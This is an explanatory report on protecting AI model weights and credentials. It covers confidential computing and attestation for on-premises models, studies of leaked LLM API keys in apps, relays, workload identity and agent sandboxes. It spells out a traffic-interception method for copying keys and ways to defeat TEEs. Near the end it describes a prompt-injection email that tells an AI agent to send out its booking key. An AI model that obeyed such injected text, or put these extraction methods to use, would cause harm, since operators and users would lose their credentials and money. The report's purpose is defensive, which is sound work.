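Central servers are also a single point of failure. A break-in may expose many customers' prompts along with the weights, and an outage affects every app that depends on the model. Strict security can make an outage longer. At SL5, for example, RAND would forbid engineers from connecting an outside device to the isolated network, even to fix a critical fault.

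A rival may be able to copy some of a model's abilities without its weights, through distillation. The rival sends the model many prompts, collects the answers and trains another model to imitate them. The new model has different weights, and the developer can't switch it off. Limiting outgoing traffic does little to prevent this, because the rival receives the same kind of answers as any paying customer.

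Most of the experts RAND interviewed agreed that the feasibility of attacks specific to AI, including distillation, was very uncertain. But in September 2026, US agencies said that six AI firms based in China had used distillation on a large scale to extract capabilities from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026). The accusation comes from one government and doesn't by itself show how closely the resulting models match the originals.

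RAND recommends that developers look for unusual numbers or patterns of queries, block suspicious ones and suspend accounts in severe cases. Developers also need to look for patterns across accounts, since an attacker can spread queries among many fake users. But some of these checks require the developer to examine customers' prompts, which makes it harder to keep them private.

People can also use a model without permission. In April 2026, Anthropic gave about 40 companies access to Claude Mythos, which it considered too dangerous for general release because of its skill at finding security flaws. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos by reportedly guessing*, relays a Bloomberg report that a few members of a private online chat group were using the model on the day of the announcement. The group reportedly guessed where the model was located by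 combining leaked information about Anthropic's past practices with the access of one member, who worked for an Anthropic contractor.

Anthropic told Bloomberg that it was investigating a report of unauthorised access to Mythos through a contractor's systems. Bloomberg reported that the group involved had not used the model for cyberattacks but still had access. Quiroz-Gutierrez calls the incident a leak, but his article describes people using the model and gives no evidence that they obtained the weights. Anthropic could therefore still cut off their access, as it could for someone who had stolen an API credential. A security executive he interviewed thought that thousands of employees at the 40 companies probably had legitimate access, and that an outsider was bound to get in eventually.

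## Can an operator run a developer's model without being able to copy it?

Suppose a bank wants a language model to read its customers' loan files without the files leaving its own machines, but the model's developer doesn't want to give the bank a copy of the weights. In the *Introduction* to a design for such cases, the GPU maker NVIDIA points out that the two usual arrangements each protect only one side. If the bank calls the model through an API, the developer keeps its weights but receives the loan files. If the bank runs an open-weight model on its own servers, it keeps the files there, but it can do this only because that model's developer has given the weights away.

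The developer could hand over the weights under a contract that forbids copying. But it could sue only if it noticed a breach, which would be hard because copying a file leaves the original unchanged. Damages wouldn't make the weights secret again, and the contract wouldn't stop a hacker who broke into the bank's systems.

Confidential computing adds a technical barrier. The bank receives encrypted weights, and its server can decrypt them only inside a trusted execution environment (TEE), which the bank's administrators cannot read. The whole model stays inside the TEE, unlike with the partial shielding tried on phones. Pattern Labs and Anthropic add that a developer can use the same method to host a model with a cloud company without sharing the weights with that company.

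### Shutting out the machine's own administrator

A virtual machine is a simulated computer, and one physical server can run many of them. In a confidential virtual machine, the processor encrypts the memory with a key that it generates and never reveals to software. Cohere says that anyone who copies the memory from outside the processor gets only ciphertext, and that the key disappears when the machine shuts down.

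In *Confidential LLM Inference*, Chrapek, Copik and colleagues (2025) tested two Intel TEEs. Software Guard Extensions (SGX) protects a single program, and Trust Domain Extensions (TDX) protects a whole virtual machine. They found TDX much easier to use for complex software because it runs ordinary Linux. But its users have to trust that entire Linux system, while SGX needs only a thin layer of supporting software. AMD's equivalent of TDX is SEV-SNP.

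The GPU needs protection too. *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (2025) explains that NVIDIA's protected mode works only with a confidential virtual machine on the main processor. Software inside the virtual machine sends the weights and prompts to the GPU over an encrypted session, and the GPU decrypts them into a reserved region of its memory. According to Red Hat's *Enhancing AI inference security with confidential computing* (2025), hardware firewalls block the host's operating system and administrators from that region.

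NVIDIA's H100, from the GPU generation that introduced this mode, holds data in GPU memory as plaintext, so the data's secrecy depends on those firewalls. The H100 also doesn't encrypt NVLink, the fast connection between GPUs, so protected traffic between H100s has to take a slower route through the host, as Chrapek and colleagues note. Large models can't avoid this traffic because they don't fit on one GPU. The 1 TB model in the earlier example would need at least eleven of the 94 GB H100s that Chrapek and colleagues tested.

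NVIDIA says its newer HGX B200 and B300 systems encrypt NVLink and can protect up to eight GPUs together. Chrapek and colleagues report that the newer generation also encrypts GPU memory, which they expect to reduce speed somewhat.

*Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, a paper by outside researchers, reports that the driver encrypts the contents of its messages to the GPU but not the bookkeeping data of the queue that carries them. That doesn't by itself expose any weights, but much of NVIDIA's protection is proprietary, and the researchers say the proprietary components are still hard for outsiders to analyse.

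### From an encrypted file to a running model

NVIDIA has published a reference architecture, last updated in June 2026, for running proprietary models on a customer's own servers. NVIDIA's *Attestation and Key-Release Flow* describes the sequence, which in the bank's case would run as follows:

1. The developer builds the software for the virtual machine and encrypts the weights *W* with a data key *d*. It stores *d* in a key management service, together with a policy that lists the software and hardware allowed to receive it.
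2. The bank switches on the protected modes of its processor and GPU, then starts the developer's virtual machine.
3. As the virtual machine starts, the system measures each piece of software. A measurement is a hash, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the software.
4. A checking service, the verifier, sends the virtual machine a nonce, which is a random number for one-time use. The virtual machine returns signed evidence about the processor, the GPU and the measurements, all tied to that nonce.
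5. The verifier compares the evidence with the approved values. It rejects unknown software, unexpected firmware, a disabled security feature or a GPU in the wrong mode.
6. If everything matches, the key management service sends *d* to the virtual machine.
7. The virtual machine decrypts *W* in protected memory and begins to accept requests.

The nonce prevents the bank from recording a good report and replaying it later from a machine that would fail the check.

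The bank's network carries the message in step 6, so the key service can't send *d* in plaintext. In Pattern Labs and Anthropic's design, the program in the TEE creates a new public key *p* and a matching private key that stays in the TEE. The program puts *p* in its signed report. The key service replies with Encrypt(*p*, *d*), which only the private key can decrypt. If *p* were sent outside the signed report, the bank could replace it with its own public key and read the reply.

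*PAL\*M* (Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues, 2026) describes how signing works in two stages on Intel's TDX. The processor first adds a checksum, made with a secret key, to the measurements. The host's software then passes the result to a small Intel program in its own protected enclave, which validates the checksum and signs the final report. The bank controls the host's software, but if it altered the measurements, the checksum would no longer match.

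The verifier checks the processor and the GPU together because, as Intel explains, trust in the GPU's protected mode depends on the processor's TEE. The chip makers often run the verifier themselves. Cohere uses Intel's service for its own product, and CENSUS, a security firm that tested this kind of system on Google's cloud, used services from both Intel and NVIDIA. The bank and the developer then no longer have to trust each other with the weights, but both have to trust the chip makers.

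### Approved software can still be unsafe

Attestation identifies the software in the TEE but doesn't establish that it is safe. This matters to the bank because the developer wrote the program that will read the loan files. NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model* lists a malicious virtual machine from the developer among the dangers the design doesn't prevent. The bank's main defence is its control of the network, which lets it block any connection it hasn't approved.

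Pattern Labs and Anthropic want all the parties to be able to read the program's source code. They also want no party to have to trust another's build, since whoever builds the program could secretly add code to it. They prefer a reproducible build, in which the same source code always produces exactly the same file. The bank and the developer each build the program and compare the files.

NVIDIA asks for less, expecting the parties to agree on signed software, network paths and logging rules without full access to each other's source code. But it says high-assurance deployments may still need a source review or outside audit, especially of code that handles customers' data. That seems to include a program that reads loan files.

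Bugs are a risk for the developer too, because its program has to accept whatever the bank sends, and a malformed request might make a badly written program reveal part of its memory. NVIDIA's *CVM Image and Model Lifecycle* therefore limits the virtual machine to what it needs to run the model and prove its identity, and disables remote login. Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn against allowing a debug mode, since someone who can inspect the program while it holds the weights can probably copy them.

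Even a flawless program would let the bank send as many requests as its hardware could handle. NVIDIA says the developer doesn't see the inputs or outputs, which is what the bank wants. But the developer then can't watch for unusual query patterns that may reveal distillation, or tell whether someone at the bank is using the model for fraud.

### Who controls the key, and what can revocation do?

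The key service's policy determines which machines can decrypt the weights, so the developer needs to control that policy. In NVIDIA's *Reference Implementations*, the developer controls the policy for the model's keys, and the customer controls the servers. The example uses products from the security company Fortanix to check the attestation and store the keys. These services can run in Fortanix's cloud or on the customer's premises.

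NVIDIA's key-release sequence puts the keys in an on-premises service, which is a problem if the premises belong to the bank. Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that when another party hosts the key service and only software enforces the key-release policy, that party is technically able to decrypt the weights. A developer that accepts a key service in the bank's building therefore needs it to run in tamper-resistant hardware that the bank can't reconfigure. Alternatively, the developer can host the key service itself, but then the bank can't restart the model while the connection to that service is down.

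A developer may want to cut the bank off because of an unpaid bill, a suspected theft or a newly discovered danger in the model. NVIDIA's *Appendix E. Failure Modes and Acceptance Tests* includes a test for this. After the developer disables the key, the virtual machine should fail to decrypt the model the next time it starts.

Disabling the key doesn't affect a virtual machine that is already running, so revocation may have no effect until the next restart, which could be months away. The developer can't switch the machine off because the bank controls the power and the network.

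A developer could prepare for this by writing the program to request permission again every day and erase the weights if it gets no reply. The bank couldn't remove the check, because an altered program would have a different measurement and would never receive the key. But a day-long outage at the key service would stop a model that the bank was using properly.

Revocation also leaves the bank with the encrypted file, which it could read if *d* ever leaked.

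Old versions of the program are also a risk. Suppose researchers find a bug in version 3 that lets a specially written prompt expose the weights, and the developer releases version 4. If the policy still accepts version 3, a dishonest operator can start the old program, receive the key as usual and exploit the bug. Pattern Labs and Anthropic call this "bring your own vulnerable enclave". Attestation would not prevent it, because the report would correctly identify version 3, which the policy accepts. The developer has to remove version 3's measurement from the policy as soon as it learns of the bug.

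A strict policy also makes repairs slower. According to NVIDIA's *Operations and Failure Handling*, an operator can restart or replace the virtual machine in an emergency, but doing so doesn't give the operator access to the keys. If the repair changes a component that the system measures, the key service withholds the key until someone has reviewed and registered the new measurement. A bank that installs an urgent security update may have to wait for that approval before it can run the model again.

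### How much slower is a protected model?

Chrapek and colleagues measured the overhead of this protection using Llama 2, a family of open models from Meta. In the processor tests shown here, each request contained 1,024 tokens and each answer 128. They compared the protected processors with the same machines running unprotected, and the protected GPU with an ordinary rented one.

| Protection | Hardware | Overhead |
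|---|---|---|
| SGX | One 32-core Intel processor | 4.8% to 6.2% |
| TDX | One 32-core Intel processor | 5.5% to 10.7% |
| TDX | Two such processors | 12.1% to 23.8% |
| SGX | Two such processors | Up to 230% |
| NVIDIA confidential GPU | One H100, running the 7-billion-parameter model | 4.4% to 7.5% |

Part of the overhead of TDX comes from using a virtual machine, since an ordinary one with no security features was 1.8% to 5.4% slower than the bare machine. Five other open models with 6 to 8 billion parameters had overheads of 3.1% to 13.1%, so the results aren't limited to Llama 2.

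The slowdown is greater with two processors because they have to encrypt everything they send each other. The software that manages the TEEs also places data without regard to which processor needs it, though better software could reduce this problem. The slowdown matters for larger models. The 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 didn't fit in one processor's memory, and under TDX it took more than the 200 milliseconds per word that the researchers treat as a comfortable reading speed.

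On the GPU, most of the overhead comes from starting each task and moving data between the chips, so it shrinks as the GPU does more work per task, whether from longer requests or from handling more of them at once. For light use, a protected CPU can be cheaper. With small batches of requests, the confidential GPU cost up to twice as much per token, and the two cost the same at a batch size of 128.

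These percentages probably understate the overhead of protecting a leading model, because the GPU test used a small model on one GPU. A model spread over several machines constantly moves data between them. Chrapek and colleagues cite a measurement in which data moved between machines with confidential H100s at only 3 GB per second, compared with 40 GB per second between ordinary ones. Intel supported the study and provided hardware, although the researchers published their configuration so that others can repeat the tests.

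### What if the operator opens the machine?

NVIDIA says its design prevents administrators from reading protected memory and thieves from copying plaintext weights off a disk. It also states that the design doesn't cover physical attacks or side channels. Cohere lists both as remaining risks in its own product.

When a model runs in a cloud company's data centre, the customer who might want the weights has no physical access to the hardware. But a bank that runs the model in its own building can open the server at any time, with nobody from the developer watching.

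Battering RAM, WireTap and TEE.fail, three attacks published in 2025, target the memory bus, the wiring between a processor and its memory. Chantasantitam and colleagues exclude devices fitted to the memory bus and physical swapping of GPUs from their system's threat model. Pattern Labs and Anthropic, however, count both physical access and theft of the key that signs attestation reports among the risks of relying on a TEE.

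Leaking a signing key is worse than leaking the contents of one machine's memory. An operator who has the key can run the developer's program on an ordinary computer and sign a false report that it is running in a TEE. The key service checks the signature, finds the expected measurements and sends *d*. The operator can then decrypt the weights and copy them, while the developer's log shows a normal, approved request.

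The developer can make this harder by releasing keys only to particular servers that it has inspected, sealing their cases and putting them in a locked room with cameras. It can also refuse reports signed with a key that the chip maker has cancelled, although the chip maker can cancel a stolen key only after someone discovers the theft. The seals and cameras help only if someone the developer trusts can check them, which brings back some of the trust that the TEE was supposed to replace.

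Pattern Labs and Anthropic point out that RAND calls for TEEs to protect against physical attacks at its two highest security levels. NVIDIA's architecture doesn't meet that condition on its own. A developer that considers theft of its model a danger to the public would therefore have a weak case for placing the weights in a building that a possible thief controls.

The barrier is more useful when a reputable bank runs a commercial model. It stops remote intruders, and administrators who could otherwise just copy a file. Someone at the bank would have to fit a device inside a server to get past it, which would be hard to explain as an accident. That makes the developer's contract easier to enforce than it would be after a careless backup.

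The bank could also rent confidential virtual machines from a cloud company, so that neither the bank nor the developer can touch the hardware. Both would rely on the cloud company's physical security. Pattern Labs and Anthropic cite AWS, which promises in its service terms that its staff can't access customers' data on its Nitro system. AWS also had the security firm NCC Group review the system's design. But a bank that wants the model in its own building, for legal or other reasons, can't use this option.

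### Where companies use it

According to Cohere's documentation, its Model Vault Encrypted service runs models on NVIDIA GPUs inside confidential virtual machines, and customers can verify the attestation before they send any data. This is better evidence than a supplier's advertisement because Cohere is a model developer describing its own working product. But the documentation mainly covers keeping customers' prompts from Cohere and the cloud host, and has much less about keeping Cohere's weights from a customer.

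NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions* has examples closer to the bank's case. It says Fortanix and the speech-technology company Deepgram keep the weights of voice models encrypted during use on the premises of regulated organisations. It also says Dell and SpaceXAI, the developer of the Grok models, use NVIDIA's technology to protect proprietary weights in companies' own data centres. NVIDIA supplies the chips for these products, and its claims don't establish how well the protection works when customers use it.

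In October 2025, Red Hat described a joint project with the open-source community Tinfoil in which the developer delivers its weights as an encrypted package that only an attested TEE can open. Red Hat said the technology wasn't part of a supported product.

NVIDIA and Fortanix have validated their reference design on Dell servers with two AMD processors and eight GPUs each. The GPUs in one server have about 760 GiB of memory in total, so the 1 TB model wouldn't fit without compression. NVIDIA also says that the standard packages in Ubuntu 24.04, a widely used version of Linux, lack some of what the host needs. Operators who use it on the host have to install specially built packages or move to a newer release.

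## Can an app carry an API credential?

Putting the operator's API key inside an app gives every user a copy of the key, which any of them can use at the operator's expense. It is also the quickest way to build an app that uses another company's model. Mintoumba (2026), in *Why You Should Never Embed Your Gemini API Key in Client Code*, says that people adding AI to a web app usually think first of calling Google's Gemini models directly from the browser.

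### How users can read an encrypted request

TLS hides the key from strangers on the network, but the owner of the phone controls one end of the connection. He can read the key without jailbreaking the phone:

1. He runs an interception program on a laptop and sets the phone to send its traffic through it.
2. He installs his own certificate on the phone and marks it as trusted, so that the phone accepts the laptop in place of the real server.
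3. He opens the app and uses its AI feature. The laptop decrypts the request, displays it, then encrypts it again and passes it on.
4. He copies the key from the request.

Scrambling the key inside the app doesn't prevent someone from stealing it, because the app has to send it in a form the model's developer will accept. In this respect a key is easier to steal than a model's weights, which an app can use without sending them anywhere.

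Keys are even easier to extract from web pages, since every browser has tools that show a page's code and the requests it makes. Operators sometimes publish a key by accident. *Is the Google API key (AIza...) in your frontend safe?*, a guide from Abbi Labs, which scans websites for leaked keys, warns that some web-building tools copy any setting whose name has a certain prefix into the code that visitors download. An operator may think that setting is private.

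### What researchers found in 444 iPhone apps

Gao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Mind your key*, used interception to test iPhone apps for exposed access to language models. In October 2025 they searched the US App Store for model names and phrases such as "AI writer", and found 5,619 different apps. Six students working in pairs tried each app in a random sample of 1,092 on an iPhone. They were left with 444 apps after excluding 45 that they couldn't download, 63 that wouldn't install or start, 318 behind a barrier such as a compulsory subscription, and 222 in which they found no language-model feature.

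A tester then sent a preset prompt through each app while the interception program recorded the traffic. If an app ignored the phone's proxy setting, the researchers captured its traffic through a VPN instead. They found possible exposure in 421 apps and checked each by resending the recorded request, with a harmless prompt, from a computer. They got a valid reply for 282 apps (64% of the 444). Of the other 139, 66 had servers that no longer worked, 44 refused or blocked the request, and 29 had credentials that were inactive or couldn't be tested.

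The 282 apps exposed access in three ways:

- 54 sent a plaintext API key directly to a model company. OpenAI had issued 42 of the keys and Google 7. In 28 of these apps the same request also revealed the system prompt, the operator's hidden instructions to the model.
- 92 sent requests to the operator's own server, which answered without asking for any credential.
- 136 sent an access token, in most cases to the operator's own server. The researchers could copy the token and use it with prompts of their own.

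Gao and colleagues class the plaintext keys and open servers, found in 146 apps (a third of those tested), as fully exploitable. The 136 tokens are harder to judge because an app normally gives a token to a user who logs in, and that user can always copy it. A token is a problem if it lasts too long or allows much more than the app does. The researchers sent only one small request per credential, to avoid running up bills, so they couldn't tell whether a server would have stopped heavier use. A third is therefore a better figure than 64% for the share of apps that gave away access outright. It is also closer to the 26% (52 of 203 apps) in the same team's pilot study, *Your Key is Mine* (Gao, Wang and Zhang), which counted only embedded keys and open servers.

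The true share could be higher, because 143 of the 444 apps resisted interception and the researchers got past the defences of only 58. The most common defence was to ignore the phone's proxy setting, which failed in 48 of the 59 apps that relied on it alone. Only 3 of the 43 apps that combined several defences failed. But all these defences only hide the key, because someone with a jailbroken phone could use a tool such as Frida to read the request before the app encrypts it. The researchers didn't attempt this. The sample also leaves out apps that require a subscription, whose operators may have more money to spend on security.

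Some of the paper's other figures are unreliable. It reports that 142 of 355 productivity apps were exposed, which would leave 140 exposed apps among the remaining 89, so its rates for each type of app can't describe the same 444 apps. One summary in the paper also says that 26% of apps were affected, apparently a figure left over from the pilot. Help Net Security's *Hundreds of AI-powered iOS apps found exposing credentials* quotes the 26% alongside the 64%.

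The researchers told all 282 operators what they had found, waited 90 days and sent the recorded requests again.

| Result after 90 days | Plaintext keys and open servers | Tokens | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request still worked | 36 | 30 | 66 |
| Server refused it | 27 | 51 | 78 |
| Server unreachable | 47 | 36 | 83 |
| Too many requests | 9 | 0 | 9 |
| Other server error | 27 | 19 | 46 |
| Total | 146 | 136 | 282 |

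The paper's abstract says that 72% of the apps remained exploitable, but its results put the number at 66 apps, or 23%. The 72% includes every app that the researchers didn't count as fixed, even those whose servers were gone.

The count of 78 fixed apps may be too high. For the 51 that used tokens, a refusal may mean only that the old token had expired, and a fresh one from the same app might still have worked. The other 27 were clearly fixed, 15 by revoking a plaintext key and 12 by adding a check to an open server.

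Open servers made up 31 of the 36 fully exploitable cases that remained. Their operators had no leaked credential to revoke. Replacing their key from the model company wouldn't have helped, because the server would attach the new key to strangers' requests too. Among the 30 tokens that still worked, 18 had no expiry date and one was valid for a hundred years. Another was meant to last an hour, but the server accepted it 128 days after it expired.

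### How public Google Maps keys became Gemini keys

Some operators exposed access to a model after following instructions. For years, Google told website owners that the API keys for services such as Maps were safe to publish. The key has to be in the page for the map to load, and it was designed only to identify the project that should be billed. Leon, in *Google API Keys Weren't Secrets. But then Gemini Changed the Rules*, describes how such a key could become dangerous:

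1. An operator creates a key in a Google Cloud project and puts it in a web page to show a map.
2. Later, a colleague enables the Gemini API in the same project, perhaps for an internal experiment.
3. Unless somebody has restricted the Maps key, it now works for Gemini too. Google doesn't warn the operator.

Anyone who copied the key from the page could then read files the project had stored through the Gemini API, run up charges, or use up the quota and stop the operator's own service. New keys were unrestricted by default, so an operator could expose a project this way without choosing any unusual setting.

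Leon's employer, Truffle Security, searched the November 2025 edition of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and found 2,863 live keys that could access Gemini. Their owners included large financial institutions, security companies and Google. One of Google's keys had been on a public page since at least February 2023, before the Gemini API existed. The researchers successfully used it to request a list of available models.

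The security company Quokka scanned 250,000 Android apps and found more than 35,000 different Google keys embedded in them, according to The Hacker News' *Thousands of Public Google Cloud API Keys Exposed with Gemini Access* (2026). Many of those keys may have had no access to Gemini.

It is less clear how often thieves used this route. The Hacker News reported in February 2026 that nobody knew of a confirmed case, but relayed a Reddit user's claim that a stolen Google key had led to $82,314 in charges in two days, compared with the user's normal $180 a month. Truffle Security's *Google Fixes the Gemini API Key Privilege Escalation Issue* (2026) adds reports of bills for $10,000 and $1 million. These are the victims' own accounts, and they don't establish that the stolen keys were originally Maps keys.

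When Leon reported the problem on 21 November 2025, Google replied that the keys were working as intended. It reclassified the problem as a bug on 2 December, after he sent examples from Google's own websites, and soon began blocking the exposed keys from Gemini. On 19 June 2026, Google stopped accepting unrestricted keys for Gemini. New keys from AI Studio, its website for Gemini developers, are now "auth keys", which belong to a specific service account and work only with Gemini by default. Google also announced that Gemini would reject all the older standard keys from September 2026.

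Truffle Security considers the core problem solved, because enabling Gemini can no longer turn a Maps key into a Gemini key. An auth key is still a secret, and Google tells operators never to put one in a web page or mobile app.

Some owners found it hard to tell which key was at risk. In the forum post *Email about "Secure your Gemini API access by Jun 19, 2026" seems wrong*, one owner describes receiving Google's warning, checking every project in the organisation and failing to find the key it referred to.

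A key's sensitivity depends on what other services accept it for, and that can change years after an operator publishes it. Operators can limit the danger by giving each key one purpose, restricting it to one service when they create it, and reviewing old keys before enabling anything new in the same project. Google also lets them restrict a key to certain websites, but Abbi Labs points out that a script can fake the part of a request that names the website.

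### Putting a server between the app and the model

The usual solution is a relay, a server run by the operator that holds the long-lived key and calls the model for the app. In the medical-letter app from earlier, a request would go through these steps:

1. The user logs in, and the operator's login service gives the app a signed token that names the user and expires in an hour.
2. The app sends the letter and the token to the relay.
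3. The relay checks the signature and the expiry time, and confirms that the account is still active.
4. The relay checks how much the user has already sent that day and refuses the request if it exceeds the limit.
5. The relay writes the request to the model itself. It chooses the model, adds the operator's instructions and sets a maximum length for the answer. The app supplies only the letter.
6. The relay attaches the API key, sends the request and returns the answer to the app.

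An operator who omits steps 1 to 4 has built the same kind of open server as the 92 in the iPhone study. The key is safe from copying on the server, but a stranger can still use it by sending requests through the server.

Step 5 prevents another kind of misuse. Gao and colleagues describe an open server that accepted the model's name, the system prompt and the maximum length from whoever sent the request, so a stranger could use it as a general chatbot at the operator's expense. A user with a valid login could do the same if the relay passed on whatever they sent. If the system prompt is fixed, the user has to get the model to ignore its instructions, and a length limit keeps the cost of each attempt low.

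Per-user limits cap the damage from a copied token. If a letter costs one cent to process and each user may send 20 a day, a thief with one token can cost the operator at most 20 cents a day. But a thief who creates a thousand accounts can cost the operator $200 a day, so the operator also needs limits on new accounts and on total spending. An attacker can still deliberately use up the total limit and shut out honest users.

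Google recommends billing alerts, which are useful but don't stop the spending. If the Reddit user's account is accurate, the charges averaged about $1,700 an hour, and an alert at midnight might have gone unread until morning.

A relay also costs money to run and can slow down each request. It gives its operator access to users' prompts in plaintext, which an app could avoid by connecting directly to the model company.

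### Short-lived tokens for direct connections

Sending everything through a relay can add a noticeable delay to each reply in a live conversation, so some model companies let an app connect directly with a short-lived token. The operator's server uses its long-lived key to request the token, then passes the token to a logged-in user's app, which uses it to open a connection. Google's *Release notes* page lists "ephemeral tokens" under the Live API, its service for real-time conversation. In July 2026, Tech Dev Notes' *Gemini Docs* (2026) recorded an update to the instructions for creating them.

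The user can still intercept the token, but it is worth much less than the operator's key. At $1,700 an hour, a thief with a ten-minute token could spend about $280 before it expired. A well-designed token also works for only one session with one model and can't read stored files or create other tokens.

The operator's server still has to check who is asking for a token. If it gives tokens to anyone who asks, a thief can request a new one every ten minutes. The model company also has to enforce the expiry time. In the iPhone study, a server accepted a one-hour token four months after it had expired.

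With this method, the operator no longer sees each request, so it can't apply its own checks and has to rely on whatever limits the model company can attach to the token.

### What app attestation adds

A login identifies the user but not the program that sent the request. A user can log in normally, copy the token and run a script that sends requests all day. App attestation makes this harder by requiring evidence that a request comes from a genuine copy of the app. On an iPhone, for example, the app can obtain this evidence through Apple's App Attest service and send it to the operator's server, which checks it before answering. This resembles the attestation used with TEEs, but it checks the user's app rather than the program that runs the model.

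Mintoumba recommends Firebase AI Logic, a Google service that calls Gemini for an app, together with App Check, which handles the attestation. Firerun's *Firebase Blocks AI Logic Apps Without App Check on Nov. 2* (2026) lists the supported methods, which include App Attest on Apple devices, Play Integrity on Android, and reCAPTCHA Enterprise on the web.

Google set 2 November 2026 as the date to start requiring App Check in every project using Firebase AI Logic, although operators could postpone it until 21 January 2027. Once the requirement applies, old app versions that lack App Check lose access to Gemini. Operators therefore have to choose between cutting off people who haven't updated and leaving Gemini open to abuse for longer.

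Attestation would stop a stranger who has copied only a server's address and request format. It is weaker against someone who controls a real phone and can make the genuine app send the requests, much as Pastuszak did with an encrypted model. It is weaker still on the web, where visitors can change a page's code in their own browsers and reCAPTCHA is mainly designed to distinguish people from bots. Attestation doesn't identify the user, so the operator also needs logins to limit each person's use.

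### When users supply their own key

An app can safely hold an API key that belongs to the user. In this arrangement, often called "bring your own key", the user opens an account with the model company, creates a key and pastes it into the app. The user can still read the key, but they pay for whatever they do with it. Gao and colleagues excluded apps that required users to supply a key, so their results don't cover this arrangement.

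The main risk is now to the user, who has to trust the app. A dishonest or badly written app could send the key to someone else, and if the key gives access to stored files, those files are exposed too. The safest design keeps the key in the phone's protected storage and sends it only to the model company. If the app sends it to the operator's server instead, the operator may end up with thousands of users' keys, and one break-in could expose them all. Users can reduce the damage by creating a separate key for each app, with a low spending limit where the model company offers one.

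Using one's own key can also cause problems. In *Request to Restore Standard ‘AIza’ API Key Format for My Account*, a Gemini user writes that Google now gives him only keys in its new format, which many of his other tools reject. He asks Google to let him create keys in the old format until those tools support the new one. Anyone replacing a stolen key would have the same problem.

The arrangement works well for programmers' tools, whose users often already have an account with a model company. It would work poorly for the medical-letter app, because few patients will open a developer account and set up billing to understand a letter from a hospital.

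## Where should servers and AI agents get their credentials?

The relay in the medical-letter app keeps the operator's API key away from users, but the relay has to get the key from somewhere. The simplest method is to write the key into the relay's code. Everyone who can read the code then has the key, including contractors and anyone who copies the code later. Deleting the key from the latest version doesn't help much, because version control software keeps the old versions too.

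Many operators put the key in a configuration file or an environment variable, a setting that the operating system passes to a program when it starts. That keeps the key out of the code, but any software library the relay loads can still read the key, including a library that a stranger has tampered with.

### From secret stores to workload identity

A secret store is a server that keeps an organisation's credentials encrypted and gives each one only to programs permitted to use it. It resembles the key management service described earlier, except that it returns the secret itself, because the relay has to attach the API key to its requests. The operator can replace a key in one place and, after a break-in, check the store's log to see which keys the affected server had fetched.

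The store needs a way to recognise the relay. If the relay uses a password, the password has to be stored in a file, and anyone who reads that file can fetch every key the relay is allowed to have. The API key also stays valid until someone revokes it, however carefully the store protects its own copy.

Workload identity deals with both problems. A workload is a running program, such as the relay. The cloud company that runs the relay already knows which program it started and on which machine, so it can vouch for the relay with a signed token that soon expires. OpenAI's *Workload identity federation* and Anthropic's *Workload Identity Federation* explain how operators can use such tokens in place of stored API keys. If the relay ran on Google's cloud and called an OpenAI model, the exchange would go like this:

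1. In advance, the operator's administrator registers Google with OpenAI as a trusted identity provider. The administrator also links the relay's Google identity to a service account at OpenAI, which is an account for a program and not a person.
2. The relay asks Google's metadata server, a service that only programs on that machine can reach, for a signed identity token. The request names the token's audience, meaning the service that should accept it.
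3. The relay sends the identity token to OpenAI's token service, whose address and message format appear in OpenAI's *Workload identity token exchange*.
4. OpenAI checks who issued the token, the signature and the audience. It then compares the details of the relay's identity with the link that the administrator set up.
5. OpenAI sends back an access token. According to Defakto's *Tutorial*, from a company whose own identity service works with OpenAI's, this never outlives the identity token.
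6. The relay attaches the access token to its requests to the model, and repeats steps 2 to 5 when it needs a new one.

OpenAI tells operators not to create or download a Google key file for this exchange, so the relay stores no long-lived secret that a thief could steal.

The audience check stops another company that receives one of the relay's identity tokens from using it at OpenAI. The comparison of identity details in step 4 is just as important. GitHub Actions, a service that runs automated jobs for programmers, can also act as the identity provider, and it signs tokens for all its customers. If an operator's rule accepted any GitHub token with the right audience, a stranger could run his own job and get access to the operator's OpenAI account, so the rule has to name the operator's own repository.

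Anthropic's system works in much the same way. According to *Secure access to the Claude Platform with Workload Identity Federation*, each service account has roles that limit what its tokens can do, and each program can have its own account and audit trail. When ten programs share one API key, the operator can't easily tell which of them sent a suspicious request.

A thief who finds an access token in an old log or backup cannot use it once it has expired. An intruder who is still running code on the relay can keep requesting new tokens until the operator removes him or disables the service account. The login that can edit the rule in step 1 needs strong protection, as does the login that can edit a decryption policy.

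Many services still accept only passwords or ordinary API keys, so an operator that uses workload identity wherever it can will probably need a secret store for the rest.

### What changes when an agent has the credential

An agent is a model that calls tools, for instance to read email, run code or change files, and uses the results to decide what to do next. The relay uses its API key only as programmed, but an agent's use of a key depends on the text it has just read, some of which may come from strangers.

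If the medical-letter app adds an agent that reads a patient's email and books follow-up appointments, the agent will need an API key for the clinic's booking system. The operator might put that key in the agent's instructions. A stranger could then email the patient a message telling any AI assistant that reads it to reply with its booking key. The model receives the operator's instructions and the stranger's message as one sequence of text, and it may obey the stranger. This attack is called prompt injection. Developers train models to resist it, but an operator can't rely on a model to refuse every time.

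Moving the key from the instructions to a file or an environment variable makes little difference if the agent can run commands, because it can read both. Even without an attack, an agent can disclose the key by printing all its settings while investigating an error. The key then ends up in the log and in the conversation that goes to the model's developer. Loganathan (2026), in *How Auth Proxy secures network access for LangSmith agent sandboxes*, names malicious software packages as another danger, since agents often install packages as they work.

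Short-lived tokens help less with AI agents than with ordinary servers, because an agent can leak a token seconds after receiving it and a thief's software can use it immediately.

### Adding the credential outside the agent

A safer arrangement is to run the agent in a sandbox, an isolated environment with limited access to the rest of the machine, and never put the credential inside. A proxy outside the sandbox adds the credential to the agent's requests. Docker, a company that makes software for running programs in isolation, uses this design for its agent sandboxes. For the booking agent, it would work as follows:

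1. The agent writes a request to the clinic's booking system, with a meaningless placeholder where the key should be.
2. The proxy intercepts the request and checks whether it is going to a service on the operator's list.
3. If it is, the proxy looks up the real key, which is stored outside the sandbox, and writes it over the placeholder.
4. The proxy sends the request to the clinic and passes the reply back to the agent.

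To do this, the proxy has to decrypt the agent's traffic, much as the iPhone study decrypted app traffic. The proxy can therefore read everything that passes between the agent and the clinic, so it needs about as much protection as the relay.

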